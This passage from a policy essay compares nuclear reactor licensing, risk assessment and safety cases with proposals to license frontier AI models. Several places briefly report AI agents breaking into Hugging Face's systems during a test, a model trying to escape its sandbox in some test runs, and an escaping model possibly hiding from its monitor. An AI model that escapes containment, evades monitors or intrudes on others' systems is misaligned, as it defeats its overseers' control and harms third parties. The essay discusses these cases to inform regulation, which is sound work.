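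Part 53 is a third option that does not assume a water-cooled reactor. Previously, a company with a different design had to request exemptions from Part 50 or Part 52. Part 53 changes what the company has to show more than it changes the order of approvals.

| | Part 50 | Part 52 | Part 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Construction permit, then operating license | One combined license | Either route |
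| Design needed before construction | General description | Nearly complete | Depends on the route |
| Main drawback | Expensive changes late in construction | Design changes may need approval | Little experience with it so far |

The 18-month deadline in Executive Order 14300 can speed up a review, but it does not determine how much of the design the NRC should see before a company starts building.

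### Hearings, courts and delay

Public hearings let local people challenge decisions that affect them, and they force the regulator to defend its reasoning. They also take time. Longstreth and colleagues count one hearing in 1966 at which opponents mounted a major challenge, and nine in 1970. The average wait for a construction permit nearly tripled over that period.

The AEC's workload was growing far faster than its staff, so opponents were probably not the main cause of the slowdown. The agency would have slowed down even if nobody had come to the hearings.

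A court decision then added more work. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC's rules kept this work small. Its hearing boards could ignore environmental questions that nobody raised, and they had to accept other agencies' findings on matters such as water pollution. Opponents of two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued the AEC.

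In July 1971 Judge Skelly Wright, writing for a federal appeals court, held that the AEC had to weigh environmental costs itself for each plant, whether or not anyone objected. He also rejected the AEC's plan to postpone this review at some plants until the operating license stage, because by then changes would be so expensive that the agency would have few real choices left. Douglas had unsuccessfully made much the same argument about safety ten years earlier.

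Longstreth and colleagues estimate that the ruling added about two years to every licensing decision then before the AEC. The AEC also had to revisit earlier decisions. The ruling therefore made the delays of the 1970s worse, but it came too late to have caused the rise between 1966 and 1970.

Federal AI licenses could raise the same issue. An opponent might argue that a license to train a model also approves the electricity and water its data center will use, and that the regulator must study both. Congress could prevent years of lawsuits by stating in the law which effects the regulator must consider. Congress should also decide who may challenge an approval, since a public hearing on a dangerous ability could teach people how to use it.

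### Early proposals to license AI

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent body would have licensed companies that built advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition.

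Congress did not enact the framework. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. His change of mind matters because both proposals depended partly on the industry's support, which is easier to give when nobody has said what a license covers.

### What counts as a frontier model

The 1954 Act could define a reactor by what it physically does, which is to sustain a chain reaction. A frontier model works much like smaller and harmless models, so the law needs some other way to pick it out. Proposals in 2026 have used several:

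| Proposal | What brings a company or model under the rules |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations; extra duties above $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million in computing to train the system, and at least $500 million earned from it in the previous year |
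| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous abilities, at levels the Commerce Department would set |
| National AI Charter Act | Being an "AI company," with approval by Congress itself above a value of $1 billion |

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, has the advantage that a company can estimate it in advance. A common estimate is six times the number of numerical settings in the model times the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion settings and 50 trillion tokens would need about 1.5 × 10²⁶ calculations, which is over the FRONTIER Act's limit. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill with the same limit failed in the state senate.

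Compute is a poor measure of danger. If better methods cut the calculations needed by two-thirds in a year, a competitor could build an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations and fall below the limit. Lowering the limit would cover that model, but also many harmless ones. A regulator with the power to adjust the limit could keep up with better methods more easily than Congress can.

Spending and revenue limits protect small companies. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that smaller innovators could then spend their time building technology. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July version, explains that every developer above the compute limit has to report on its models and on safety incidents. Larger developers must also register, publish a safety plan and pay for an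 independent audit each year.

Revenue is a bad test for a new model because the model has not earned anything yet. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, illustrates the problem. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the agent was using an unreleased model in an internal test. The bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents in structured testing, so it might not have applied to the breach that prompted it.

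The most direct approach is to measure what a model can do. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department decide which abilities pose a serious risk, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. But nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so a regulator cannot use this test to decide who needs permission to train one. The regulator can instead use compute to decide which companies must notify it before training, then use measured abilities to decide which models need a full review afterward.

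### Training, internal use or release

A license could cover training a model, using it inside the company, or releasing it to customers. In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed requiring approval at release. Under her framework, no covered model could be released until an independent audit had confirmed that it met federal standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

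Approval at release comes too late for some of the dangers, though it is a familiar idea and would be fairly easy to enforce. A reactor sits idle until its owner loads fuel, but a model can cause harm as soon as the company gives it access to tools or a network. The Hugging Face breach happened before OpenAI had released the model involved. Someone could also steal an unreleased model. To match the reactor rule, a company would need the regulator's approval before using a new model internally.

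On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring companies to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, and letting the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Having to assess risks before training is a lighter duty than having to obtain a permit.

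His proposal went further than the draft bill that Anthropic was showing lawmakers in October. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft might even make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic also put off training its next model, on its own initiative, by at least six weeks to improve security. Delaying a model before training costs far less than shelving it once it is finished.

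Other proposals would license the company or stop the work. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill, would require an AI company to hold a public charter and renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company." The framework would also require approval of high-risk systems before release, which makes sense because a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

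Senator Bernie Sanders would make companies suspend advanced AI work until a new federal department had set safety requirements, and would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most areas. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that this limit would be hard to define in law. His plan would avoid the mistake the AEC made with Fermi 1, because no company could spend money on a model before the government had decided what to require of it. But it would also stop useful work until the department had written its rules.

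### Three bills in Congress

Three bills had become the main options by early December 2026. Targeted News Service dates the introduction of Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act to December 3. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act, and Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain in their comparison:

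| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's role before release | Must approve the model | Sets standards the model must meet, and can block it | Can block a dangerous model |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent organizations |
| Covers internal use | Approval applies to release | Yes, testing comes first | Duties to disclose and audit AI-led development |
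| Republican sponsor | None | Maloy | None on the revision so far |

The MONITOR Act is closest to a reactor license because a company cannot release a model until the regulator approves it. The FRONTIER Act only gives the government the power to block a release, which companies will prefer, but an overworked regulator may let a dangerous model through. Under the MONITOR Act, an overworked regulator delays releases, so it needs enough staff to avoid becoming the main obstacle to every release.

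A deadline can greatly weaken an approval rule. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticized a framework that required federal testing before release but gave the testers no power to block a model. A developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Under Executive Order 14300, by contrast, the NRC loses some fees if it misses a deadline, but the company still has no license. The Institute also thinks that with only about five frontier companies, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

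The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating development itself. The regulator could limit how quickly a company's models gain abilities, or how much the company puts into building them. It could also require people to keep a meaningful role in AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Like a construction permit, these powers let the government say no before the product exists, though a limit on growth is much harder to define than a building site.

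The draft would also delay most requirements until 18 months after the bill became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. An electric utility would consider 18 months quick, but several generations of frontier models could come out in that time. The regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, but in the meantime the largest companies could start with simpler duties, such as giving notice before a large training run.

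The revised FRONTIER Act requires the least of companies and sets no binding federal safety standards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Rep. Lori Trahan planned to add disclosure and audits for companies whose AI systems help build new models. The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in property damage from one incident. This definition specifies which disasters a company should prepare for, but not how unlikely the company has to make them.

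None of these bills had become law by early December, and any that do not pass before this Congress ends in January must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, while President Trump keeps his veto. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects some interest from both parties but considers the timing and scope of any law uncertain. Maloy's support may give the SAFE AI Act an advantage. She says companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

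Some states have already adopted lighter rules. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. These laws give the public more information about a model, but publishing a plan is much easier than persuading a regulator that it is good enough.

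### A two-step license for an imaginary model

Suppose a company wants to train the model described earlier, with 500 billion settings and 50 trillion tokens. Imagine that the law requires a training permit first and an operating license before anyone puts the finished model to work, inside the company or outside it. The regulator could learn different things at each step:

| Question | Before training | After training |
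|---|---|---|
| How large is the training run? | Yes, from the company's plan | Yes, from its records |
| Could someone steal the model? | Partly, by testing the data center's security | Better, by testing it with the real model in place |
| Has the company removed dangerous material from the training data? | Mostly, by checking the data | Yes, except for what the filters missed |
| What can the model do? | Only a forecast from smaller models | Partly, because tests can miss an ability |
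| Will it act outside its instructions? | No | Partly, in the situations tested |
| Do its safeguards work? | Only on earlier models | Yes, against the attacks tried so far |

The training permit would mostly cover the company and its preparations. The regulator could check security, ask who has the authority to stop the training run, and require tests at set points during it. It could not honestly find that the finished model would be safe. The AEC had the same difficulty with Fermi 1 but much less excuse, because its engineers could have run more experiments before construction began.

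An approach like Part 52's could make the second decision fairer. Before training starts, the company and the regulator could agree on the tests and on the results that would bar the model from use. A rule that the model must not help an untrained person make a biological weapon is easier to set before anyone has spent $500 million on it. The agreement would need to allow new tests, because the model might have a dangerous ability that nobody expected.

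Refusing a license might also be easier for an AI model than it was for a reactor. A utility cannot move a finished plant to a safer place, but an AI company can train a model further, add safeguards or offer it only to certain customers. The regulator could also approve a model for answering questions but not for running other software by itself. With these options available, however, a regulator under pressure may accept a weak safeguard to avoid refusing a license.

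Early approvals like those in Part 52 would save less work for AI than for reactors, because utilities build the same certified design many times, whereas each new frontier model is a new design. But a company may use the same data center, security system and testing methods for several models, so the regulator could approve those once and spend its time on what has changed.

The company will keep changing the model after release, so the license also has to say which changes need another review. The NRC lets plant owners make many changes on their own, but they must ask first if a change would make an accident more than minimally more likely or create a new kind of accident. A similar rule for the imaginary model could require a new review when the company:

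- trains it further and its score rises on a test of dangerous abilities;
- gives it new tools or lets it work much longer without supervision;
- weakens or removes a safeguard;
- learns of an attack that defeats a safeguard the regulator relied on.

The last of these has already happened without any settled procedure. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the June export controls on Anthropic's best models to Amazon researchers, who reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. The Commerce Department imposed the controls within about a day, and the public got one of the models back 18 days later. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. A licensing law could have let the regulator act just as fast, while requiring it to state the problem and what the company had to fix.

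Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download should require a separate approval, with a higher standard. The NRC can close a plant that turns out to be unsafe, and an AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, revoking the license would not recover their copies.

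## How safe is safe enough: rules, probabilities and safety cases

A regulator that can refuse a license needs a standard for deciding when to grant one. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public without defining it, so the AEC and later the NRC had to decide what it meant. They started with fixed engineering rules and later added estimates of how often accidents would happen. Britain's nuclear regulator instead expects each company to argue in writing that its plant is safe. People who want safety standards for frontier AI have borrowed from all three approaches.

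### Fixed rules and layers of protection

The AEC's oldest method was to choose some serious accidents, called design-basis accidents, and require every plant to withstand them. The best known is a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the core. The company has to calculate what would happen next and show that its safety equipment would keep the damage within fixed limits.

The NRC requires this calculation to be pessimistic. The company must assume that the plant has lost its outside electricity and that one piece of safety equipment has also failed, whichever failure would do the most harm. The traditional method also assumes 20 percent more decay heat than the standard estimate. The calculation gives a clear pass or fail, and an inspector can later check that the plant still matches it.

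The weakness is that a real accident may not be on the list. Two pumps might fail where the rule assumed one, or an operator might switch off equipment that was working. Engineers therefore also rely on defense in depth. The National Academies describe this as several independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on a single layer, however strong. In a water-cooled reactor, the fuel tubes, pressure vessel and containment building are three barriers against a release of radioactive material. Spare pumps and generators protect these barriers, and emergency plans protect the public if the barriers fail.

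Extra layers of protection help much less if one cause can defeat several of them. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry started when a worker used a candle to check for air leaks and ignited the material sealing a gap around cables. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission records that the fire burned for more than seven hours. Cables for separate safety systems ran through the same area, so the fire could damage them all at once.

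### The emergency-cooling hearings

The AEC's lack of emergency-cooling tests became a public controversy in the early 1970s. The NRC traces the controversy to the Loss of Fluid Test (LOFT), a test reactor in Idaho. While preparing for LOFT, researchers drained the water from a small, electrically heated model of a reactor and turned on its emergency cooling. Most of the new water flowed out through a broken pipe in the model before it reached the core. The model was too small to prove that a real plant would behave the same way, but the AEC's calculations had not predicted the result.

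In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules on emergency cooling, and in January 1972 it opened a public hearing on them. Opponents led by the Union of Concerned Scientists questioned the AEC's experts in detail. Several engineers on the AEC's staff and at Oak Ridge National Laboratory turned out to have serious doubts. The AEC had gone ahead despite a 1971 warning from two of its own reviewers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, that nobody could predict the performance of emergency cooling accurately enough to base licenses on the predictions.

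The sessions ran until July 1973, and that December the AEC announced its final rule. It set five limits on what a company's calculations could show after a loss of cooling water, which the NRC has kept:

- the metal tubes around the fuel get no hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C);
- no more than 17 percent of a tube's thickness oxidizes at any point;
- the hot metal produces no more than 1 percent of the hydrogen it would release if all the tubing around the fuel reacted with steam;
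- the core keeps a shape that water can still cool;
- cooling continues for as long as the decay heat requires it.

These limits are based on how the tubes fail. Zirconium, the main metal in them, reacts with steam when very hot. The reaction produces more heat and makes the metal brittle, so a tube may shatter when cold water reaches it. The interim rules had allowed temperatures up to 2,300°F. The AEC's staff lowered that figure in the final version because of experiments on brittle tubes, and added the oxidation limit, according to the staff's explanation published by the NRC.

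The hearings damaged the AEC's reputation but improved its rules. Engineers who disagreed with their managers were heard in public, and the AEC had to connect its limits to experiments. The limits also turned out to be cautious. When LOFT tested a nuclear core in the late 1970s, the fuel stayed cooler than the official method predicted.

Fixed limits can also become outdated. The NRC (2014) proposed replacing these limits after researchers found new ways for the tubes to become brittle. Twelve years later, eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* was still written for uranium oxide fuel in two named kinds of tubing. In 2022, the NRC opened for comment another petition to drop the temperature and oxidation limits altogether.

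### The Reactor Safety Study

A fixed rule specifies which accidents a company must prepare for, but not how likely they are. E&E News' *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate* describes a long argument inside the AEC and NRC over whether to rely on layers of protection or on probabilities. The case for probabilities depended heavily on one study.

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the chances and consequences of a major accident. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, explains how difficult this was, because a modern reactor had thousands of safety components. Nor could Rasmussen's team count past meltdowns, since no large American power plant had had one. They studied two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and built up the probability of an accident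 from smaller failures:

1. They listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and estimated how often each would happen.
2. For each one they drew an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system either works or fails.
3. For each safety system they drew a fault tree. This starts with the system failing and works backward to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could cause it.
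4. They filled in failure rates from nuclear plants and other industries.
5. They multiplied the probabilities along each path and added up all the paths that ended in a melted core.
6. They estimated how much radiation would escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people it would harm.

The final report, WASH-1400, came out in October 1975. It put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one every 200 years in a fleet of 100 reactors. It also estimated that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. The executive summary used reassuring comparisons, including the claim that 100 reactors were about as likely as falling meteors to kill 1,000 people.

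These comparisons caused much of the trouble that followed. In 1977 the NRC asked a group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. But it also found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, and the group could not tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. It also thought the executive summary described the report poorly.

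In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the summary of the Reactor Safety Study and stopped treating the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. The NRC's history page *The Reactor Safety Study* traces the study's troubles to the AEC's role as a promoter of nuclear power. The AEC was trying to win over the public, so it had good reason to turn an uncertain calculation into a simple message.

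The study was much more useful for finding weak points. Engineers had focused on the largest pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, ordinary equipment faults and human mistakes contributed more to the risk. Wellock credits the study with identifying weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident, which happened two months after the NRC withdrew its support for the study, restored the study's reputation.

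The NRC then used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) more widely. In 1988 it asked every plant owner to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used PRA to do so. In 1995 it formally encouraged PRA throughout its work. Longstreth and colleagues describe two warnings from government auditors. The General Accounting Office welcomed PRA but warned against making it the main basis for a decision, because the data were limited. In 1997 the NRC's own inspector general asked why risk-informed rules had neither cut costs nor improved safety.

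The NRC has used probabilities to supplement its older rules, which engineers wrote using their own judgment, rather than to replace them. The National Academies describe probabilities as an overlay that the NRC uses to tighten or relax those rules. Owners of existing plants mostly like this approach because they value stable rules. Some companies with new designs want to depart much further from the old requirements, though others, including Oklo, have found probabilistic risk assessment too burdensome for a very small reactor. The NRC's 2023 draft of Part 53 offered both a version built around probabilistic risk assessment and one that did not require it.

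### The 1986 safety goals

Once the NRC could estimate risk, it had to decide how much was acceptable. In August 1986 it adopted two numerical goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the added risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the added risk of dying from cancer should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

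At the time, an American's chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first goal allowed about 5 in 10 million. The chance of dying from cancer was about 2 in 1,000, so the second goal allowed about 2 in a million.

These goals are hard to use directly because whether a plant meets them depends on the weather, the local population and how quickly people evacuate. The NRC therefore uses a simpler benchmark, a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. Core damage frequency is the estimated rate of accidents that seriously damage the fuel. A plant that exceeds this rate does not automatically lose its license, because the safety goals are separate from the legal requirement of adequate protection.

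### A worked example

Suppose a fault stops a plant's normal cooling once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Two backup systems can take over, and the core suffers serious damage only if both fail. The first fails 1 time in 100, and the second 1 time in 50. If nothing connects the two failures, the yearly frequency of core damage is:

0.1 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 0.00002

That is 2 in 100,000 a year, well below the benchmark. Now suppose both backups depend on the same cooling-water supply. In 10 percent of the cases where the first backup fails, the same problem also disables the second. In the other 90 percent, the second still has its usual 1-in-50 chance of failing. Once the first backup has failed, the chance that the second fails too is:

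0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118

The yearly frequency becomes:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.118 = 0.000118

This is about 1.2 in 10,000, nearly six times the first answer and over the benchmark. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A real assessment adds up thousands of paths like this one, so a single missed connection can make the total far too low.

The same calculation shows which repair would help most:

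| Change to the plant | Core damage per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| None | 1.18 |
| Make the second backup fail ten times less often on its own | 1.02 |
| Cut the shared cause from 10 percent to 1 percent | 0.30 |

Separating the water supplies removes about three-quarters of the risk, while buying a much better second backup hardly reduces it. Separating the supplies is the better repair even if the data are poor. If the first fault actually happened three times as often as the company thought, or a third as often, the original estimate of the risk would range from about 0.4 to 3.5 in 10,000, and nobody could tell whether the plant met the benchmark.

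### Safety cases in Britain

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. A company with a British nuclear license must write safety cases for its plant and keep them up to date. The Office for Nuclear Regulation examines the argument and can refuse permission for important steps, such as starting up a reactor. It prescribes fewer design details than the NRC does and gives the company more choice of method.

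The company must also reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable," which means making an improvement unless its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The regulator publishes numerical targets to help its inspectors judge the result. A site's total risk of accidents that would kill 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and ideally below 1 in 10 million.

Safety cases suit a new technology because the regulator does not have to foresee every design. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that they spread after a series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s, which made people question whether following design rules got companies to think about safety as a whole. In a safety case, the company has to explain why its evidence is enough, and the reviewer should assume the system is unsafe until the company shows otherwise.

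Safety cases can also become paperwork that nobody believes or checks. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the crash. The people who wrote and approved it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most people who work with them consider them effective.

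### Choosing a threshold for AI

Buhl and colleagues illustrate how a safety case for AI could define unacceptable risk. In their example, a model would fail if it had at least a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing an event that killed 1,000 or more people. This threshold uses the same probability as Britain's stricter nuclear target but applies it to disasters ten times as large, and to each model instead of each site.

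Nobody could prove from experience alone that a model met this standard. Reaching even 95 percent confidence would require the model to run for about 30 million years without a disaster, or 30 million identical copies to run for one year without one. The company would have to rely on calculations and arguments, as reactor owners do, but it would know much less about how its product works.

The NRC's 1986 goals would also be a bad model for AI if copied directly. A reactor accident mainly threatens people near one plant, so it makes sense to limit each neighbor's risk. An AI disaster could affect the whole country at once. If the NRC's limit of a 5 in 10 million risk of death per year applied to every American, it would allow about 170 expected deaths a year, and even a 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing everyone in the country. A limit on the chance of very large disasters, like the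 British target for accidents that kill 100 people, would fit AI better.

Companies mostly avoid these numbers and use thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that companies also set conditions for stopping development if their safeguards are too weak. A capability is easier to test than the yearly risk of a disaster. But a company still has to explain why a model just below the threshold is safe enough. The model's safety depends on how many people use it, what tools it has and how well its safeguards work.

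The federal government has its own threshold, but the public cannot see it. Under a June 2026 executive order, national security agencies use a classified test to measure models' hacking abilities. If a model scores high enough, the government may ask for up to 30 days' access before the developer gives it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation wants government-funded research centers to check that work.

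Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a detailed hacking test could help attackers. But the doubts about emergency cooling became public because outsiders could question the AEC's experts about specific numbers. If a threshold is classified, those questions would have to come from experts with security clearance from outside the agency that set it.

### Safety cases for AI

Buhl and colleagues break a safety case for AI into four parts:

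| Part | Example for a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Scope | Anyone with a free account can use the model, with automated monitoring for misuse |
| Objective | The yearly chance of a disaster stays below a stated limit |
| Argument | The model cannot do certain dangerous things, so it cannot cause such a disaster |
| Evidence | Capability tests, attacks by outside experts and forecasts of how users could improve the model |

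The argument in this example is the easiest to make, but it stops working once a model gains a dangerous ability. The company then has to argue that its safeguards would stop people from using that ability, or that the model would not use it to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to make these later arguments reliably. They also suggest that a safety case should have an expiry point. In the example, the safety margin allows for a year of improvements in techniques for using the model, and the company must write a new safety case once improvements use up that margin.

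*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) raises two objections to safety cases. A company that wants a convincing argument may describe the model's use too narrowly and leave out the most worrying situations. And if the argument depends on a chain of claims, one false claim can invalidate the whole case. A regulator could deal with the first problem by setting the scope itself. The second is harder to solve, because a company may need several arguments that do not depend on the same test.

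OpenAI began moving toward safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI said it was working toward full safety cases, but admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for nuclear power because models can behave in new ways each time they become more capable.

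According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's training guidelines require someone from another team to write a dissent to each safety case, and the training team must answer it. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader each have a veto. If nobody responds to a serious safety alert in time, training stops automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines did not cover using or releasing a finished model.

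A required dissent is a good idea because an OpenAI team has to reply to it, whereas AEC managers could ignore the internal memos that doubters wrote. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, still doubted that completing everything on OpenAI's list would prove that a sufficiently advanced system was safe. The process also has no regulator. OpenAI writes the case, reviews it and decides whether to continue, and everyone with a veto works for the company.

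By November, OpenAI had started using safety cases and had agreed to let four outside groups test some of its claims. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims that one of the groups, Apollo Research, would examine. Two of them are that training did not reward a model for secretly working against its developer, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind any such behavior. Because these claims are specific enough to disprove, they are much more useful than a general promise that training is safe.

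### Can anyone calculate AI risk without failure data?

Wisakanto and colleagues want to adapt PRA to AI. An assessor starts with a model's capabilities, knowledge and available tools, then traces how these could lead to harm. The assessor also works backward from possible disasters to their possible causes. Because good data are scarce, the assessor places each risk in a broad band for likelihood and another for severity, usually a factor of ten wide, and records the reasons. A workbook combines these ratings into a report card.

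One objection to this approach is that nobody has failure rates for the parts of a neural network. A reactor engineer can look up how often a certain kind of valve sticks, but an AI developer cannot say how often any group of a model's billions of numerical settings "fails." Wisakanto and colleagues accept this, and add that a model can fail in new ways and that its developer keeps changing it. They write that, to a traditional assessor, this is like studying a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

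Early PRA found important weaknesses in reactors despite poor data, which is a fair but limited argument for using it on AI. Rasmussen's team had no record of meltdowns, but they did have records of pump failures, valve failures and power cuts, and drawings of how the parts fitted together. AI developers have no record of disasters either, and they lack most of the information that made up for this in reactors.

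Developers do have some data on how whole models behave. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its sandbox, a restricted computer environment, in 1.5 percent of test runs. A calculation could start from such a rate, although the rate in ordinary use may be very different.

Suppose a model tries to escape in 1.5 percent of runs, the sandbox fails to stop 1 attempt in 100, and the monitor misses 1 escape in 50. If the two safeguards fail independently, about three escapes in every million runs go unnoticed. But a model that can get out of the sandbox may also be good at hiding from the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the escapes, the number rises to 75 per million runs. The figures for the safeguards are invented, but the example shows why whether safeguards fail together can matter more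 than how reliable each one is.

AI systems may have more of these connections than reactors do. Thousands of copies of a model can share the same flaw, and they can work together, as hundreds of agents did in the Hugging Face attack. A company may use one model to monitor another that it trained in nearly the same way. Unlike a burst pipe in a reactor, an AI agent might also try to get around safeguards such as a monitor.

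This also makes defense in depth harder to achieve. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left in October 2026, wants AI companies to have layers of redundancy like those at nuclear plants, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company already uses several layers, and that the Hugging Face attack showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. A regulator should ask for the layers to be tested together, with a model that is trying to defeat them, because testing each layer separately would miss how they affect one another.

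The objection is therefore a strong argument against using PRA to certify that an AI model is safe, but a much weaker one against using it to decide what to fix. No regulator should accept a calculated risk of 1 in 10 million when the biggest numbers in the calculation are guesses. But drawing the paths to a disaster can show that several safeguards depend on one monitor or one password, and a company does not need exact probabilities to correct that. Lewis's group drew nearly the same distinction in 1978, when it supported Rasmussen's method but did not trust how certain his results appeared.

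### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that AI regulators start with broad principles, such as requiring a model to be safe and secure, and watch closely how companies apply them. They would then write more detailed rules as they learned what worked. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they can become outdated or encourage companies to do only what the rules require.

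Their advice depends partly on the companies knowing more than the regulator about how to make AI safe, and on the regulator being better at judging a company's methods than at inventing its own. They also assume that the companies' interests differ from the public's, so they want close supervision from the start. A regulator without enough skilled staff would struggle under this plan, because broad principles require it to judge each company's case separately.

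Reactor regulation developed in a similar order. The AEC judged early plants largely case by case, then published general design criteria in 1971. It set numerical limits for emergency cooling in 1973, only after utilities had ordered dozens of large plants that depended on such cooling. An AI regulator that waits to set limits until it understands everything could be just as late.

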